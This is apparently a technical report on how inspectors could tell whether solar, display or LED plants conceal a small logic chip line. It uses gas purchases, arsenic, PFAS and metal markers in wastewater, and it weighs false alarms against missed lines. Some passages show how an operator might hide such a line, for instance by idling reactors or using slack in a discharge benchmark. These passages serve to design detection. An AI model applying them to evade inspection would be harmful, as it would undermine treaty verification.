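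Stack tests, which the permit requires within 180 days of start-up, would help settle the question. But after chemical spills at the site, Silfab agreed in March 2026 to keep start-up on hold for all work with hydrofluoric acid and regulated chemicals (Tega Cay Sun, *SCDES and Silfab Solar Sign Compliance Agreement Following Fort Mill Spills*, 2026).

Like TSMC in Arizona, Silfab accepted limits that keep it below the major-source thresholds for hazardous air pollutants, so such limits don't distinguish a solar plant from a logic fab.

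Lists of regulated chemicals can also mislead by omitting important ones. SCDES's *Frequently Asked Questions* names three regulated substances that Silfab plans to store: silane, hydrochloric acid and anhydrous ammonia. Hydrofluoric acid, one of the plant's main acids, isn't among them because the accident-prevention rules cover it only at concentrations of 50% or more, and Silfab would store it at 49%.

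### Silane use in the four kinds of plant

The table below compares silane use. The solar figures come from Han's Laser, and the others are estimates.

The films described for the Wisconsin display plant take about 1.8 grams of silane per square metre, and the display estimate assumes that 10 to 30% of the gas ends up on the glass. The logic estimate starts from Fab 8's N2O emissions. It assumes that oxide recipes use 10 to 40 times as much N2O as silane by volume, and that nitride and silicon films double the silane total. LED makers need only traces of silane to dope the crystal, so the LED estimate mainly covers the silane for a protective oxide layer 0.5 to 1 micrometre thick.

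| Plant | Area processed per year | Silane, tonnes a year | Silane, grams per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, 3.8 GW | 16.4 million m² | 124 | 7.6 |
| Display, 90,000 large sheets a month | 10.7 million m² | 60–190 | 6–18 |
| Logic, Fab 8 in 2024 | 22,000 m² | 2–8 | 90–360 |
| LED, 100,000 wafers of 150 mm a month | 21,000 m² | 0.1–0.5 | 3–23 |

A logic fab uses far more silane per square metre than a solar plant because it deposits many more films, but it processes so little area that its total is small. On these estimates, a line making 1,000 logic wafers a month would need roughly 80 to 300 kilograms of silane a year. The Zhangjiagang plant would use about 355 kilograms a day. Its silane would arrive in four-tonne trailers, each lasting about 11 days.

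Even a complete set of silane purchase records would be of little use to an inspector. Han's Laser gives the plant's annual silane use as 124 tonnes in the purchase list and 97 tonnes in the overall materials balance. The 27-tonne difference is about 90 to 350 times what the small logic line would use in a year.

The dust forecast supports the higher figure. The plant expects 34 tonnes of silane to pass through the deposition machines unreacted. Each kilogram that burns makes 1.87 kilograms of silica, so the burners should produce about 63 tonnes of silica. This matches the dust totals for the two silane steps. Bag filters catch most of this dust before the exhaust reaches the scrubbers.

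Silica dust doesn't identify a solar plant either. Choi and Lee (2022), in *Physicochemical Characteristics and Occupational Exposure of Silica Particles as Byproducts in a Semiconductor Sub Fab*, examined dust from the exhaust scrubbers of a 300 mm wafer fab. The dust was amorphous silica, made up of clumped primary particles, each 10 to 90 nanometres across. Some samples also contained fluorine, which Choi and Lee attributed to the NF3 used to clean chambers.

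Fluorine in the dust could be a useful clue at a plant like Zhangjiagang, where the silane burners and hydrofluoric acid baths have separate ducts. Its absence would mean little, because Choi and Lee found fluorine in only some of their samples.

### NF3, CF4 and SF6

The purchase list for Zhangjiagang contains no NF3, CF4 or SF6. The plant cleans silicon nitride off its equipment with liquid instead. Wafers go through the machines that deposit the nitride in graphite holders called boats, which get coated along with the wafers. Cleaning machines soak the boats in hydrofluoric acid for about six hours and then rinse them. This washing is the plant's largest source of fluoride vapour, and the rinsing uses about 10% of its purified water.

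Silfab's planned chemistry looks similar. Charlotte Stories' *Inside Fort Mill's Silfab Solar Factory* summarizes the company's filings and names hydrofluoric acid, silane and ammonia, but none of the three fluorinated gases. Two designs don't prove that every TOPCon line avoids these gases, but the expected amount at such a plant is zero or close to it.

That makes NF3 much better evidence at a TOPCon plant than at a display plant. At Fab 8's estimated rate, a line making 1,000 logic wafers a month would need about 6.6 tonnes of NF3 a year, or roughly 550 kilograms a month, and would release about 350 kilograms of CF4 a year. Both quantities could go unnoticed within a display plant's normal use, but at a TOPCon plant they would need an explanation.

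Some older lines used CF4 plasma to remove the conducting layer from wafer edges, but wet etching has largely replaced it. Makers of heterojunction cells, which have very thin amorphous silicon films on both sides, commonly clean their deposition chambers with NF3.

By a rough calculation, a plant with Zhangjiagang's area would need about 4 tonnes of NF3 a year for the cleaning reaction alone, assuming that the films on a heterojunction cell total 30 nanometres and that the chamber walls collect as much silicon as the cells. Actual use could be several times higher. An operator who claimed to be switching to heterojunction cells could therefore explain NF3 deliveries, but would also have to show the new deposition machines.

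### Logic steps that a cell plant doesn't have

| Step in a logic fab | What an ordinary cell plant does instead | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patterning with photoresist and TMAH developer | Marks lines with lasers and printing screens | Some makers of copper-plated cells use a resist as a mask |
| Plasma etching with fluorinated gases | Etches in hydrofluoric acid and sodium hydroxide | Older lines that etch wafer edges with CF4 |
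| Copper plating for wiring | Prints and fires silver paste | Some makers of high-efficiency cells plate copper |
| Chemical-mechanical polishing, which grinds each layer flat with an abrasive slurry | Smooths the back of the wafer in an alkaline bath | None common |
| Rinsing in the finest grades of ultrapure water | Purifies water by reverse osmosis and electrical removal of ions | Some plants add further polishing steps |

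The water system at Zhangjiagang could supply 270 cubic metres an hour, and production would need about 167. The spare water would be plenty for a small logic line, but it would not be pure enough. A logic fab adds ultraviolet lamps to break down organic matter, membranes to remove dissolved gas, and very fine filters at the end of the loop. An inspector could recognise that equipment without seeing the production floor, though it might be quite small, because a hidden line would need to treat only its own water.

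Chinese documents use a term for the smoothing bath that translates as "alkaline polishing", so a keyword search could mistake it for a chipmaking step, even though the bath uses no abrasive slurry.

Photoresist and slurry would be better evidence of a chip fab than copper, because several solar cell makers have worked to replace expensive silver with copper. Inspectors can look for these materials in store rooms and delivery records, and some of their residues reach the wastewater.

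### Thin-film plants

First Solar, an American company, makes panels without silicon wafers. It coats large sheets of glass with cadmium telluride, a light-absorbing compound, and turns them into finished panels in one continuous process. IEA PVPS estimates that the company makes more than 90% of the world's cadmium telluride panels. Its process has fewer steps than silicon cell production and needs no texturing bath or diffusion furnaces.

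Cadmium and tellurium in filters, sludge or wastewater would point to a cadmium telluride solar plant, which should lack the large streams of fluoride and burnt silane found at a crystalline-silicon plant. A logic line would be harder to hide there, because the operator would have no obvious reason to buy silicon wafers, dopant gases or large amounts of hydrofluoric acid.

Photoresist may be weaker evidence of chipmaking at a thin-film solar plant than at a silicon one. Cadmium telluride makers use lasers to cut the coating into separate cells, and some fill the cuts with photoresist to prevent short circuits. An inspector who found photoresist there would need to check whether the plant also had the fine lithography machines that chipmaking requires.

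## An LED plant: ammonia, hydrogen and arsine

Photoresist doesn't distinguish an LED plant from a chip fab, because LED makers use it on every wafer. They also use many of the same machines. The impact report for an ultraviolet LED plant in Hangzhou, China, 至芯半导体's *深紫外 UVC芯片项目*, lists lithography machines, plasma etchers and plasma deposition chambers. It also lists MOCVD reactors, which grow the light-emitting crystal and are unusual in a chip fab. These reactors use most of an LED plant's electricity, and those that make blue LEDs need very large amounts of ammonia.

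The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) published an inventory of what a maker needed in 2012 to turn a three-inch sapphire wafer into blue LEDs, which lamp makers combine with a yellow phosphor to get white light. Two consultancies supplied most of the quantities. The inventory leaves out direct emissions for lack of data.

### Growing gallium nitride

A reactor heats a whole tray of wafers at once. One popular model of the time held 42 two-inch wafers or six six-inch ones. Hydrogen and ammonia first treat the hot sapphire surface. The reactor then cools to about 550°C to grow a thin starting layer, and heats up again to as much as 1,200°C. Trimethylgallium vapour and ammonia react above the wafers to form the main crystal:

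Ga(CH3)3 + NH3 → GaN + 3 CH4

The main layer is 3.84 micrometres thick and contains a little silicon from silane. The reactor then adds about 60 nanometres of alternating layers of indium gallium nitride and gallium nitride at 750–850°C. These layers will emit the LED's light. The last layer is 170 nanometres thick and contains some aluminium.

Ammonia breaks down slowly even at these temperatures, and hot gallium nitride tends to lose nitrogen, so LED makers feed in far more ammonia than the crystal can use. The U.S. Department of Energy lists 447 grams of ammonia and 1.47 grams of trimethylgallium per wafer, or about 2,000 molecules of ammonia per molecule of trimethylgallium. The finished layers weigh about 0.11 grams. Roughly one nitrogen atom in 19,000 therefore stays in the crystal, and the rest leave in the exhaust, mostly still as ammonia. About 90% of the gallium also misses the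 wafer and either coats the reactor or leaves as dust.

The table scales the inventory by area to the hypothetical LED plant used earlier, which makes 100,000 wafers of 150 mm a month.

| Input | Per three-inch wafer | Per m² | Hypothetical plant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 447 g | 98 kg | 2,100 tonnes |
| Hydrogen | 1.62 m³ | 355 m³ | 7.5 million m³ |
| Nitrogen | 4.42 m³ | 970 m³ | 21 million m³ |
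| Trimethylgallium | 1.47 g | 320 g | 6.8 tonnes |
| Silane | 0.24 g | 53 g | 1.1 tonnes |
| Ultrapure water | 240 litres | 53,000 litres | 1.1 million m³ |
| Electricity | 43 kWh | 9,300 kWh | 198 GWh (23 MW on average) |

The results are probably too high for a modern plant, because larger wafers leave less of each tray unused. A study by the reactor maker Aixtron found that moving from two-inch to six-inch wafers gave 52% more usable area. The silane figure is more than twice the top of the range estimated above for an LED plant, but still less than 1% of what the Zhangjiagang solar plant would use.

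Per square metre, the LED plant needs about a seventh of the water and electricity forecast for TSMC's first fab in Arizona. Display and solar plants are much further from logic fabs on this measure. Crystal growth uses 77% of the LED plant's electricity, and the later cleaning and patterning steps use all the ultrapure water. The plant uses about 20,000 cubic metres of hydrogen a day, enough to hide the roughly 5,000 that seven EUV machines might need.

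### A working plant in Weifang

Inspur Huaguang (浪潮华光)'s *LED产线智能制造自动化升级竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2024) is the completion report for a new line at a plant in Weifang, eastern China. The line makes 292,000 four-inch red LED wafers a year, using 41,172 cubic metres of city water and 3.46 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is 18,000 litres and 1,500 kilowatt-hours per square metre of wafer.

Inspur buys the wafers for this line with the crystal already grown, so the fair comparison is with the later steps in the American inventory. Those steps use about 2,200 kilowatt-hours per square metre, reasonably close to Inspur's figure. Water use differs much more, at 53,000 litres of ultrapure water per square metre in the inventory and 13,000 litres of purified water at Inspur.

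Inspur revised its water figure after start-up, which makes it more reliable than the electricity figure. The "actual" electricity use matches the planning forecast to the last digit, as does every item in the company's list of materials.

### From one reactor's ammonia to a year's ammonium sulphate

A reactor that draws 50 standard litres of ammonia a minute uses 12,000 litres, or 9.1 kilograms, in a four-hour run. The inventory's rate gives 10.4 kilograms for a tray of six 150 mm wafers, so the assumed flow is realistic. At three runs a day for 350 days, one reactor uses 9.6 tonnes a year.

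The hypothetical plant makes 1.2 million wafers a year. At six wafers a run it would need about 190 reactors of this size, fewer if they were larger. Its ammonia use would come to

190 × 9.6 = about 1,800 tonnes a year,

or five tonnes a day. The Zhangjiagang solar plant would use 252 tonnes on nearly 800 times the area.

Almost all this ammonia has to go somewhere. In a scrubber with dilute sulphuric acid, each kilogram turns into 3.9 kilograms of ammonium sulphate:

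2 NH3 + H2SO4 → (NH4)2SO4

The plant would therefore use 5,200 tonnes of sulphuric acid a year and produce about 7,000 tonnes of ammonium sulphate, roughly a truckload a day. The salt would contain 1,500 tonnes of nitrogen. If the salt were dissolved in 3,000 cubic metres of wastewater a day, the water would contain about 1,400 milligrams of ammonia nitrogen per litre. The limit on Inspur's discharge to the sewer is 45 milligrams per litre, so a plant under similar rules would have to remove about 97% of the ammonia nitrogen.

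Many operators would rather recover the ammonia for sale, burn it, or split it into nitrogen and hydrogen, which would leave little salt in the scrubber water. Ammonia deliveries are therefore a more reliable measure of crystal growth than waste. The ammonia storage is also easy to recognise on a visit. Inspur, for example, keeps protective suits, boots and five gas alarms at a separate ammonia station.

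That station presumably serves the older part of the Weifang site, which can grow the crystal on 250,000 wafers for blue LEDs a year. If those wafers are four inches across, the site would need about 190 tonnes of ammonia a year at the inventory's rate, and roughly 20 reactors of the size above. If they are two inches across, it would need 50 tonnes and five reactors.

Heavy ammonia use is good evidence that a plant grows nitride crystals, but it can't show whether the same building also makes logic chips. It is more useful as a check on what the operator declares. A plant that claims to grow blue LED wafers but buys only a small fraction of the ammonia required is either buying grown wafers from another company or using its clean room for something else.

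### Chip materials that an LED plant already buys

Inspur's purchase list would look suspicious at a solar plant. It includes nearly 70,000 silicon wafers and 23.7 tonnes a year of developer, which leaves as waste TMAH. The new equipment includes a machine for chemical-mechanical polishing. Inspur bonds the LED layers to the silicon wafers, so it doesn't need to build circuits in them. Wafer size is a simple way to tell the plant from a modern logic fab, which would use 300 mm wafers, because 60,000 of Inspur's silicon wafers are four inches across.

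Finding tungsten or germanium also doesn't rule out an LED plant. The blue LED process in the U.S. Department of Energy's inventory covers each wafer with 0.68 micrometres of tungsten, then removes part of it with a liquid etchant, so tungsten in the wastewater would be normal. Inspur evaporates germanium, along with gold and platinum, for electrical contacts. Both processes start from solid metal, so cylinders of tungsten hexafluoride or germane would still need an explanation.

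The lists are least helpful on the quantities of etching gas. Inspur reports using 140 grams of SF6 and 90 grams of a CF4 mixture in a year, for 292,000 wafers. The American inventory gives about 0.6 grams of SF6 per three-inch wafer by its volume figure, or 13 grams by its mass figure. Inspur's other gas figures are also inconsistent. The silane on its list would need seven times as much N2O as the list contains, according to the reaction Inspur gives for its silicon dioxide films.

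Neither list includes NF3, so the 6.6 tonnes a year estimated for a small logic line would be unusual at an LED plant, as it would at a TOPCon solar plant. An LED maker might clean its deposition chambers with NF3, but it deposits so little film that it should need far less.

### Arsine for crystals and arsine for implants

Red and infrared LEDs need different crystals. Growers deposit compounds of gallium, aluminium, indium, arsenic and phosphorus, usually on wafers of gallium arsenide. Arsine takes the place of ammonia in the arsenide layers, and phosphine does so in the phosphide layers:

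Ga(CH3)3 + AsH3 → GaAs + 3 CH4

Suppose a supplier grows the wafers for Inspur's new line with 3 micrometres of gallium arsenide in each, using 30 molecules of arsine for each molecule of trimethylgallium. If 30% of the gallium reaches the wafer, each gallium atom deposited takes 100 molecules of arsine. The supplier would use about 860 grams of arsine per square metre of wafer, or 2 tonnes a year, and 99% of the arsenic would end up as waste.

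Logic makers use arsine mainly for ion implantation, which puts arsenic atoms into the silicon to supply electrons. A typical 300 mm wafer might receive 10 million billion arsenic atoms per square centimetre over all its implants, or less than a milligram in total. If 2% of the gas reaches the silicon, the fab uses about 46 milligrams of arsine per wafer.

| Plant | Arsine per year | Usual supply | Arsenic waste |
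|---|---|---|---|
| Grower of 292,000 four-inch red LED wafers | 2 tonnes | High-pressure cylinders of about 20 kg, two a week | 1.9 tonnes |
| Logic fab the size of Fab 8 | 14 kg | Small low-pressure cylinders, each holding up to about 1 kg | 14 kg |
| Logic line starting 1,000 wafers a month | 0.6 kg | One small cylinder | 0.5 kg |
| Blue LED, display or silicon solar plant | Normally none | – | Normally none from arsine |

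Each estimate could be wrong several-fold, but the crystal grower uses about 1,300 times as much arsine per square metre as the logic fab, and errors of that size could not explain so large a difference.

The arsine containers differ too. For implantation, suppliers usually hold the gas on an absorbent material below atmospheric pressure, so a leaking valve draws air in instead of letting arsine out. Such a low-pressure cylinder would be poorly suited to a crystal grower, whose reactors need a much larger flow.

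Regular deliveries of large arsine cylinders therefore suggest a compound semiconductor plant rather than a logic fab, though not necessarily an LED plant. *Arsenic Separation from Arsenic-Bearing Materials and Preparation of Arsenic Products* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists solar cells, infrared detectors and wireless equipment among the uses of compound semiconductors. A single small cylinder at a blue LED plant would be more suspicious, but it would be easy to miss, and the operator could avoid needing it by using a solid source of arsenic in the implanter.

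The wafers are a second large source of arsenic at a red LED plant. If each is 350 micrometres thick, 292,000 of them contain about 2.2 tonnes of arsenic, and makers grind or dissolve much of it away. Inspur thins and saws its wafers in water but declares no discharge of the class of pollutants that includes arsenic under Chinese rules. If its wafers are gallium arsenide, that declaration needs checking. Arsenic, gallium and indium can reach rivers from such plants.

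Implantation also leaves traces that an inspector could look for inside a building. Byun, Won and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of Arsenic Exposure by Measurement of Urinary Speciated Inorganic Arsenic Metabolites*, tested 21 maintenance engineers at a Korean chip plant. Their urine contained about twice as much inorganic arsenic as that of 14 office workers at another company. Levels were highest in engineers who maintained the wafer-cleaning machines, possibly because cleaning solutions dissolve arsenic off implanted wafers. Byun and colleagues also cite earlier work that found arsenic on cloths and gloves used to service an implanter. Wipe samples from a suspect machine could therefore show what it had implanted, unless gallium arsenide dust was already present in the plant.

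### Arsenic in the air at Hsinchu

Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan, has a science park with both chip and optoelectronics plants. In August and September 2002, Chein, Hsu and colleagues measured arsenic, both as gas and as particles, in 20 of the park's stacks. Their paper, *Evaluation of arsenical emission from semiconductor and opto-electronics facilities in Hsinchu, Taiwan* (2006), reports concentrations from zero to 55.92 micrograms per cubic metre and releases from zero to 0.1427 grams an hour. Eleven of the 20 plants exceeded 0.01 grams an hour, the limit the researchers had calculated from a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.

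The plants clearly differed a lot, but the published ranges don't separate chipmakers from LED makers. Lai (2009) reports in *Spatial Impact and Risk Assessment for Atmospheric Arsenic Pollution* that the park's administration, when asked for the original monitoring report, offered it only on condition that the researchers not publish it. They used assumed values instead.

If the highest release were steady, it would total 1.25 kilograms a year. By the estimates above, that is 9% of the arsenic a logic fab the size of Fab 8 would buy, and less than 0.1% of what the red LED grower would buy. The stack therefore more likely belonged to a compound-semiconductor plant than to a chipmaker, unless the chipmaker's abatement was very poor.

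Measurements of the surrounding air are harder to interpret. Chein and colleagues found up to 120 nanograms of arsenic per cubic metre at 15 sites in the park that September and October. According to Lai, other experts disputed this result because the sampling method wasn't standard. Later surveys found much less:

| Period | Where | Arsenic in particles, ng/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2002 | 15 sites in the park | 0–120 (disputed) |
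| September 2006–May 2007 | 16 sites in the park | 3–13 |
| May 2008–January 2009 | 8 sites around the park | Undetected to 10.4 |

These later levels are not unusual for a city. Lai cites a study that found 0.16 to 29.3 nanograms near the centre of Athens.

Lai also used weather records and a standard model of how plumes spread to predict the levels around Hsinchu from the known stacks. The predictions averaged about a hundredth of the measured values, even with the stacks from 2002 and 2008 combined. Hsieh (2010), in *Use CALPUFF Model to Simulate the Distribution of Airborne Arsenic*, used a different model and also got predictions that were too low, averaging only about 0.006 nanograms for 2002. Both attributed the shortfall to incomplete emissions data.

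Some of the missing arsenic may not have come from chip or LED plants at all. An earlier study attributed it to traffic, though Lai doubted this because nobody had tested the fuel. Lai also noted that makers of display glass use arsenic compounds. In a park with such a mix of plants, a sample from a single stack is more useful than one from the open air, because an observer can compare it with that plant's purchases.

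### How much power and water an LED plant could hide

On average, Inspur's new red LED line at Weifang draws about half a megawatt and uses 137 cubic metres of water per working day. A logic line making 1,000 wafers a month would need 3 to 6 megawatts and 350 to 900 cubic metres of water a day. Adding one would multiply electricity use by 7 to 13 and water use by 4 to 8, increases too large to mistake for a change in product mix.

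The water rules might not catch it, however. China's standard for LED plants sets a benchmark of half a cubic metre of wastewater per 10,000 LED chips. Inspur's line cuts 7.49 billion chips a year, so its benchmark is 374,500 cubic metres, ten times what it discharges. The difference is about 920 cubic metres a day, enough to add the logic line's wastewater without exceeding the benchmark.

The hypothetical plant would hide the logic line better. The line would increase the plant's 23-megawatt power demand by 13 to 27%. It would increase water intake by 9 to 86%, depending on whether the plant's own use was closer to the American inventory or to Inspur's rate. Both increases would probably show in monthly records if LED output stayed the same.

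To hide the extra electricity use, an operator could keep the plant's total level by shutting down about a sixth to a third of the MOCVD reactors, but ammonia deliveries would then fall by roughly 300 to 600 tonnes a year. To keep up the declared LED output, the operator would have to buy wafers with the LED layers already grown from another company, and an inspector could ask to see the invoices.

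## What wastewater samples reveal

Observers can test wastewater for substances that the declared process shouldn't release. They can collect the samples themselves if the host country lets them open a sewer outside the fence, whereas invoices come from the operator, who may falsify them.

Much of the published work concerns the fluorinated chemicals (PFAS) in photoresists and related coatings. In *PFAS Release Mapping from Semiconductor Photolithography Processes* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association says nobody can currently make chips without these chemicals, so the operator of a hidden line couldn't leave them out.

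### Three American fabs

Jacob, Barzen-Hanson and Helbling (2021), in *Target and Nontarget Analysis of Per- and Polyfluoralkyl Substances in Wastewater*, sampled three US electronics fabs, which they call fab1, fab2 and fab3. At each fab, they took water from a drain that should carry only photolithography waste, from a point where other wastewater had joined it, and from the plant's outlet. They tested for 25 listed PFAS and measured 12 in at least one sample.

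Perfluorobutane sulfonate (PFBS) was the most concentrated PFAS. The photolithography drains contained 6,750, 8,040 and 505 nanograms of it per litre at fab1, fab2 and fab3. Jacob and colleagues attribute all of it to photoacid generators, ingredients of advanced photoresists that release a strong acid when exposed to light. The acid changes the exposed resist so that developer dissolves it.

PFBS survives ordinary wastewater treatment, so the team used the fall in its concentration to work out how much other water had mixed with the photolithography waste. At fab1 and fab2, several other PFAS were at least seven times more concentrated downstream than expected from dilution. Either other processes in the plant released them too, or larger molecules had broken down into them on the way. A list of photoresist ingredients therefore isn't enough to predict what will be at the outlet.

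The sampling method may also affect the results. The team collected fab3's photolithography sample over a period of time but took most of the others all at once. Among the photolithography samples, only fab3's contained PFBA and GenX, two of the listed compounds. Fab3 may use different chemicals, or the samples taken all at once may have missed short releases. An automatic sampler left in the sewer for a week would be less likely to miss them.

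### Listed compounds and unknown ones

In targeted analysis, a laboratory compares the sample with a pure standard of each compound on its list. This gives accurate concentrations down to a few nanograms per litre but can't detect compounds that aren't on the list. In untargeted screening, a mass spectrometer records every signal in a wide range of masses, and chemists search the record for patterns.

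Jacob and colleagues searched for families of molecules whose members differ by a repeating fluorinated unit, such as one carbon atom with two fluorine atoms. They found 41 families with 133 members and proposed structures for 15. They traced one family to an ingredient in a commercial antireflective coating, using the product's safety data sheet. The table shows how much a test for only listed compounds would have missed at the outlets.

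| Plant outlet | Listed PFAS, ng/L | Listed and unlisted PFAS, ng/L (estimated) | Listed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab1 | 623 | 1,490 | 42% |
| Fab2 | 394 | 78,700 | 0.5% |
| Fab3 | 376 | 2,170 | 17% |

The estimates are rough because the team had no standards for most of the unlisted compounds and instead compared their signals with those of similar listed ones. Still, a laboratory that tested only for listed PFAS would have ranked fab2 below fab1, although fab2's wastewater probably contained about 50 times as much PFAS per litre.

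Untargeted screening has gaps too. *Practical Guidance on Selecting Analytical Methods for PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing Wastewater* (Droz, Heron and colleagues, 2025) reports that water-soluble fluoropolymers make up about half of the PFAS that the industry uses, and that data on them are lacking. Photoacid generators are usually salts. PFBS is only the negative ion, and the positive ion is another possible marker. It contains sulfur or iodine and has fewer other uses, mainly in inks and coatings that harden under ultraviolet light. It often contains no fluorine, so a search for repeating fluorinated units would miss it.

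A compound can be useful evidence even if chemists haven't identified it. If the same 30 unexplained signals appeared in wastewater from a display plant and a known logic fab, the match would be worth investigating. A few unknown fluorinated compounds would be much weaker evidence. *Beyond Known PFAS* reports that 9 to 89% of the organic fluorine measured in raw wastewater remained unidentified.

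### Plants with different products

A Taiwanese team came closer to an outside observer's position in *Comprehensive nontargeted analysis of fluorosurfactant byproducts and reaction products in wastewater* by sampling wastewater from five semiconductor plants in three science parks before it entered the shared sewer. The team searched for characteristic molecular fragments instead of repeating families and found 83 PFAS, 29 of them new to science.

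Plants A to D made similar products, and their wastewater contained a lot of FBSE, a fluorinated surfactant, along with related compounds. Plant E made something different, and its wastewater contained none of these compounds. The team suggests that this difference could help identify production lines.

One plant is weak evidence, since plant E may have used another supplier. The team links FBSE to a 3M product that chipmakers add to hydrofluoric acid etchants, so 3M's planned exit from PFAS may make FBSE rarer. Some related compounds also appeared as impurities in commercial FBSE, so the pattern may partly reflect who made the surfactant. Droz and colleagues note that the American and Taiwanese teams found very different classes of PFAS, perhaps because chipmakers in the two places buy different chemicals.

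The chemicals also change over time. *The impact of semiconductor, electronics and optoelectronic industries* (Lin, Panchangam and Lo, 2009) reported that PFOS was the main fluorinated compound in wastewater from Taiwanese semiconductor plants, at up to 130,000 nanograms per litre. The industry has since phased out PFOS. An inspectorate would need new reference samples every few years, from logic fabs in several countries.

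### Metals near Taiwan's science parks

Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accumulation of heavy metals and trace elements in fluvial sediments*, measured ten elements in two rivers near Taichung that receive wastewater from the Central Taiwan Science Park and from older industries. The highest average concentrations at any sampling site were 1.8 micrograms per litre for gallium, 4.6 for indium, 116 for copper and 227 for molybdenum, all in effluent.

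Taiwan's limits for science-park treatment plants are 100 micrograms per litre for gallium and indium and 600 for molybdenum. A plant discharging the levels that Hsu and colleagues found could easily comply, so an observer would need the actual concentrations, not just a record of compliance.

Indium, molybdenum and gallium in wastewater, like arsenic, suggest a display or LED plant more than a logic fab. Display makers use indium in the transparent conductor and often molybdenum in the metal lines, and LED makers use gallium.

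In the river water, indium levels rose and fell with those of copper and molybdenum, and gallium levels with those of nickel and lead. Such groupings can help to separate sources, but they were absent in the sediment, where levels of all the metals increased with the amount of organic matter. Sediment also retains metals from old discharges. The science park moved its outlet in 2009, and Hsu and colleagues think that earlier discharges still contribute to the metals in one of the rivers.

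Groundwater is an even less direct record because it can mix many years of leaks from many sites. In *Gallium, Indium, and Arsenic Pollution of Groundwater from a Semiconductor Manufacturing Area*, Chen (2006) studied all three elements near Taiwanese plants, but groundwater in parts of Taiwan also contains natural arsenic.

Liquid crystals are a more specific sign of an LCD plant, though cities release them too. *Occurrence, behavior, and fate of liquid crystal monomers* (2023) found 14 of these compounds, totalling 16.8 nanograms per litre, in sewage entering a Hong Kong treatment works. A much higher level in a plant's wastewater could confirm that the plant makes LCDs, but it wouldn't show whether the plant also makes chips.

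### Candidate markers for a logic line

The table describes untreated wastewater from typical plants. Memory fabs can release everything in the logic column, so none of these substances distinguishes logic fabs from memory fabs.

| Marker | Logic | Display | Silicon solar | LED | Other sources in city sewage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMAH | High | High | Normally none | Moderate | Few |
| Fluoride | High | Moderate | Very high | Low | Tap water, glassmaking, metal finishing |
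| Copper with a corrosion inhibitor | Moderate | Moderate if the lines are copper | Only with copper-plated cells | Low | Pipes, circuit-board plants; dishwasher tablets and antifreeze |
| Polishing particles | High | Low | None, but burnt silane looks similar | Moderate | Glass and lens polishing, toothpaste |
| Tungsten | Moderate | Low | None | Some blue LEDs | Makers of hard-metal tools |
| Cobalt | Low, mostly from newer processes | None | None | None | Battery, pigment and tool makers |
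| Hafnium | Trace | None | None | None | Zirconium in ceramics and foundry sand |
| Photoacid residues such as PFBS | Low | Usually none | None | Usually none | Plastics, stain repellents, metal plating |

TMAH in wastewater can help distinguish a logic chip fab from a solar plant, but not from a display or LED plant, because display and LED makers use it too. Fluoride doesn't help distinguish a fab from any of the three. Droz and colleagues give a fluoride range of 0.66 to 100 milligrams per litre for treated fab wastewater, and the forecast for the Zhangjiagang solar plant, about 5.6 milligrams per litre, is within that range.

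Chipmakers polish copper wiring with a slurry that usually contains a corrosion inhibitor such as benzotriazole. Display makers often put similar inhibitors in their copper etchants, so finding copper and an inhibitor together is more useful for telling a chip fab from a solar or LED plant than from a display plant. Even then, an observer would have to allow for the household sources in the table.

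Silica polishing particles are hard to tell from the dust that forms when silane burns, because both are grains tens of nanometres wide. Cerium oxide particles are more distinctive, but glass polishers use them too. Treatment plants also remove most particles by making them clump and settle.

Tungsten gives a strong signal. Treated effluent from one Taiwanese science park contained up to 400 micrograms per litre, compared with less than 0.1 in an average river, and the receiving stream carried an estimated 23.5 tonnes a year to the sea. If each wafer had one 100-nanometre film, it would take 500 fabs the size of Fab 8 to leave that much tungsten on their wafers each year. Most of it must therefore have come from other sources, probably tungsten hexafluoride that missed the wafers and dissolved in scrubber water, and polishing waste. A small line could release far more tungsten than its finished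 chips contain.

Cobalt would be good evidence at a host plant's own outlet. In a city sewer, finding it together with tungsten is less convincing, because a single tool grinder could release both. Hard-metal tools are made of tungsten carbide bound with cobalt.

A small line would release very little hafnium. At 1.2 milligrams per wafer, a line starting 1,000 wafers a month would deposit 1.2 grams a month on its wafers. If it wasted ten times as much, and all the waste dissolved in 500 cubic metres of water a day, the concentration would be about 0.8 micrograms per litre. The actual concentration would be lower because most of the waste would leave as solid oxide. Measuring zirconium as well would help identify the source. Minerals normally contain 35 to 40 times as much zirconium as hafnium by weight, so a much lower ratio of zirconium to hafnium would suggest purified hafnium.

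Photoacid residues are the best of these for distinguishing chipmaking from display production. Most display and LED makers print features coarse enough for older photoresists, which don't contain fluorinated photoacid generators. But PFBS alone doesn't prove that a plant makes chips. *Linking Polycarbonate Plastics to Perfluorobutanesulfonate Emissions in Landfill Leachates* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) links it to polycarbonate, a common plastic, so a plant near a landfill could have PFBS in its sewer without making chips.

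### Combining markers

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 host plants with no hidden lines, and each of three markers turns up at 10% of them for innocent reasons. Relying on any one marker would produce 100 false alarms, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows only 20 challenge inspections in one country each year. If the markers are independent, all three would appear together at only one plant.

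Requiring all three markers also makes a real line easier to miss. If sampling has a 70% chance of detecting each marker when a line is present, it has a 34% chance of detecting all three. Requiring any two gives a 78% chance of finding the line, with about 28 false alarms.

Markers used together to identify a chip fab need to be independent of each other. Tungsten and cobalt can come from the same tool shop, so finding both is little better evidence than finding one. PFBS, tungsten and an abnormal ratio of hafnium to zirconium would be a better set, because few businesses other than a chip fab would release all three.

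*Target and Suspect Screening Integrated with Machine Learning* (Joseph, Schwichtenberg et al., 2023) used the same idea to look for PFAS fingerprints in 92 samples from sources including landfills, firefighting foam and city treatment works. Telling whether a display plant also has a small logic line is harder, because display production supplies most of the mixture in the wastewater.

### Dilution and shared treatment works

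The Hsinchu Science Park discharges 104,842 cubic metres of treated water a day, according to *Multivariate analyses to evaluate the contamination, ecological risk, and source apportionment*. The river that receives it also drains an area with more than 500 factories, including electroplaters and glassmakers. The Hsinchu Science Park Administration (2022) publishes water-quality data for its treatment works, but each one mixes wastewater from many plants.

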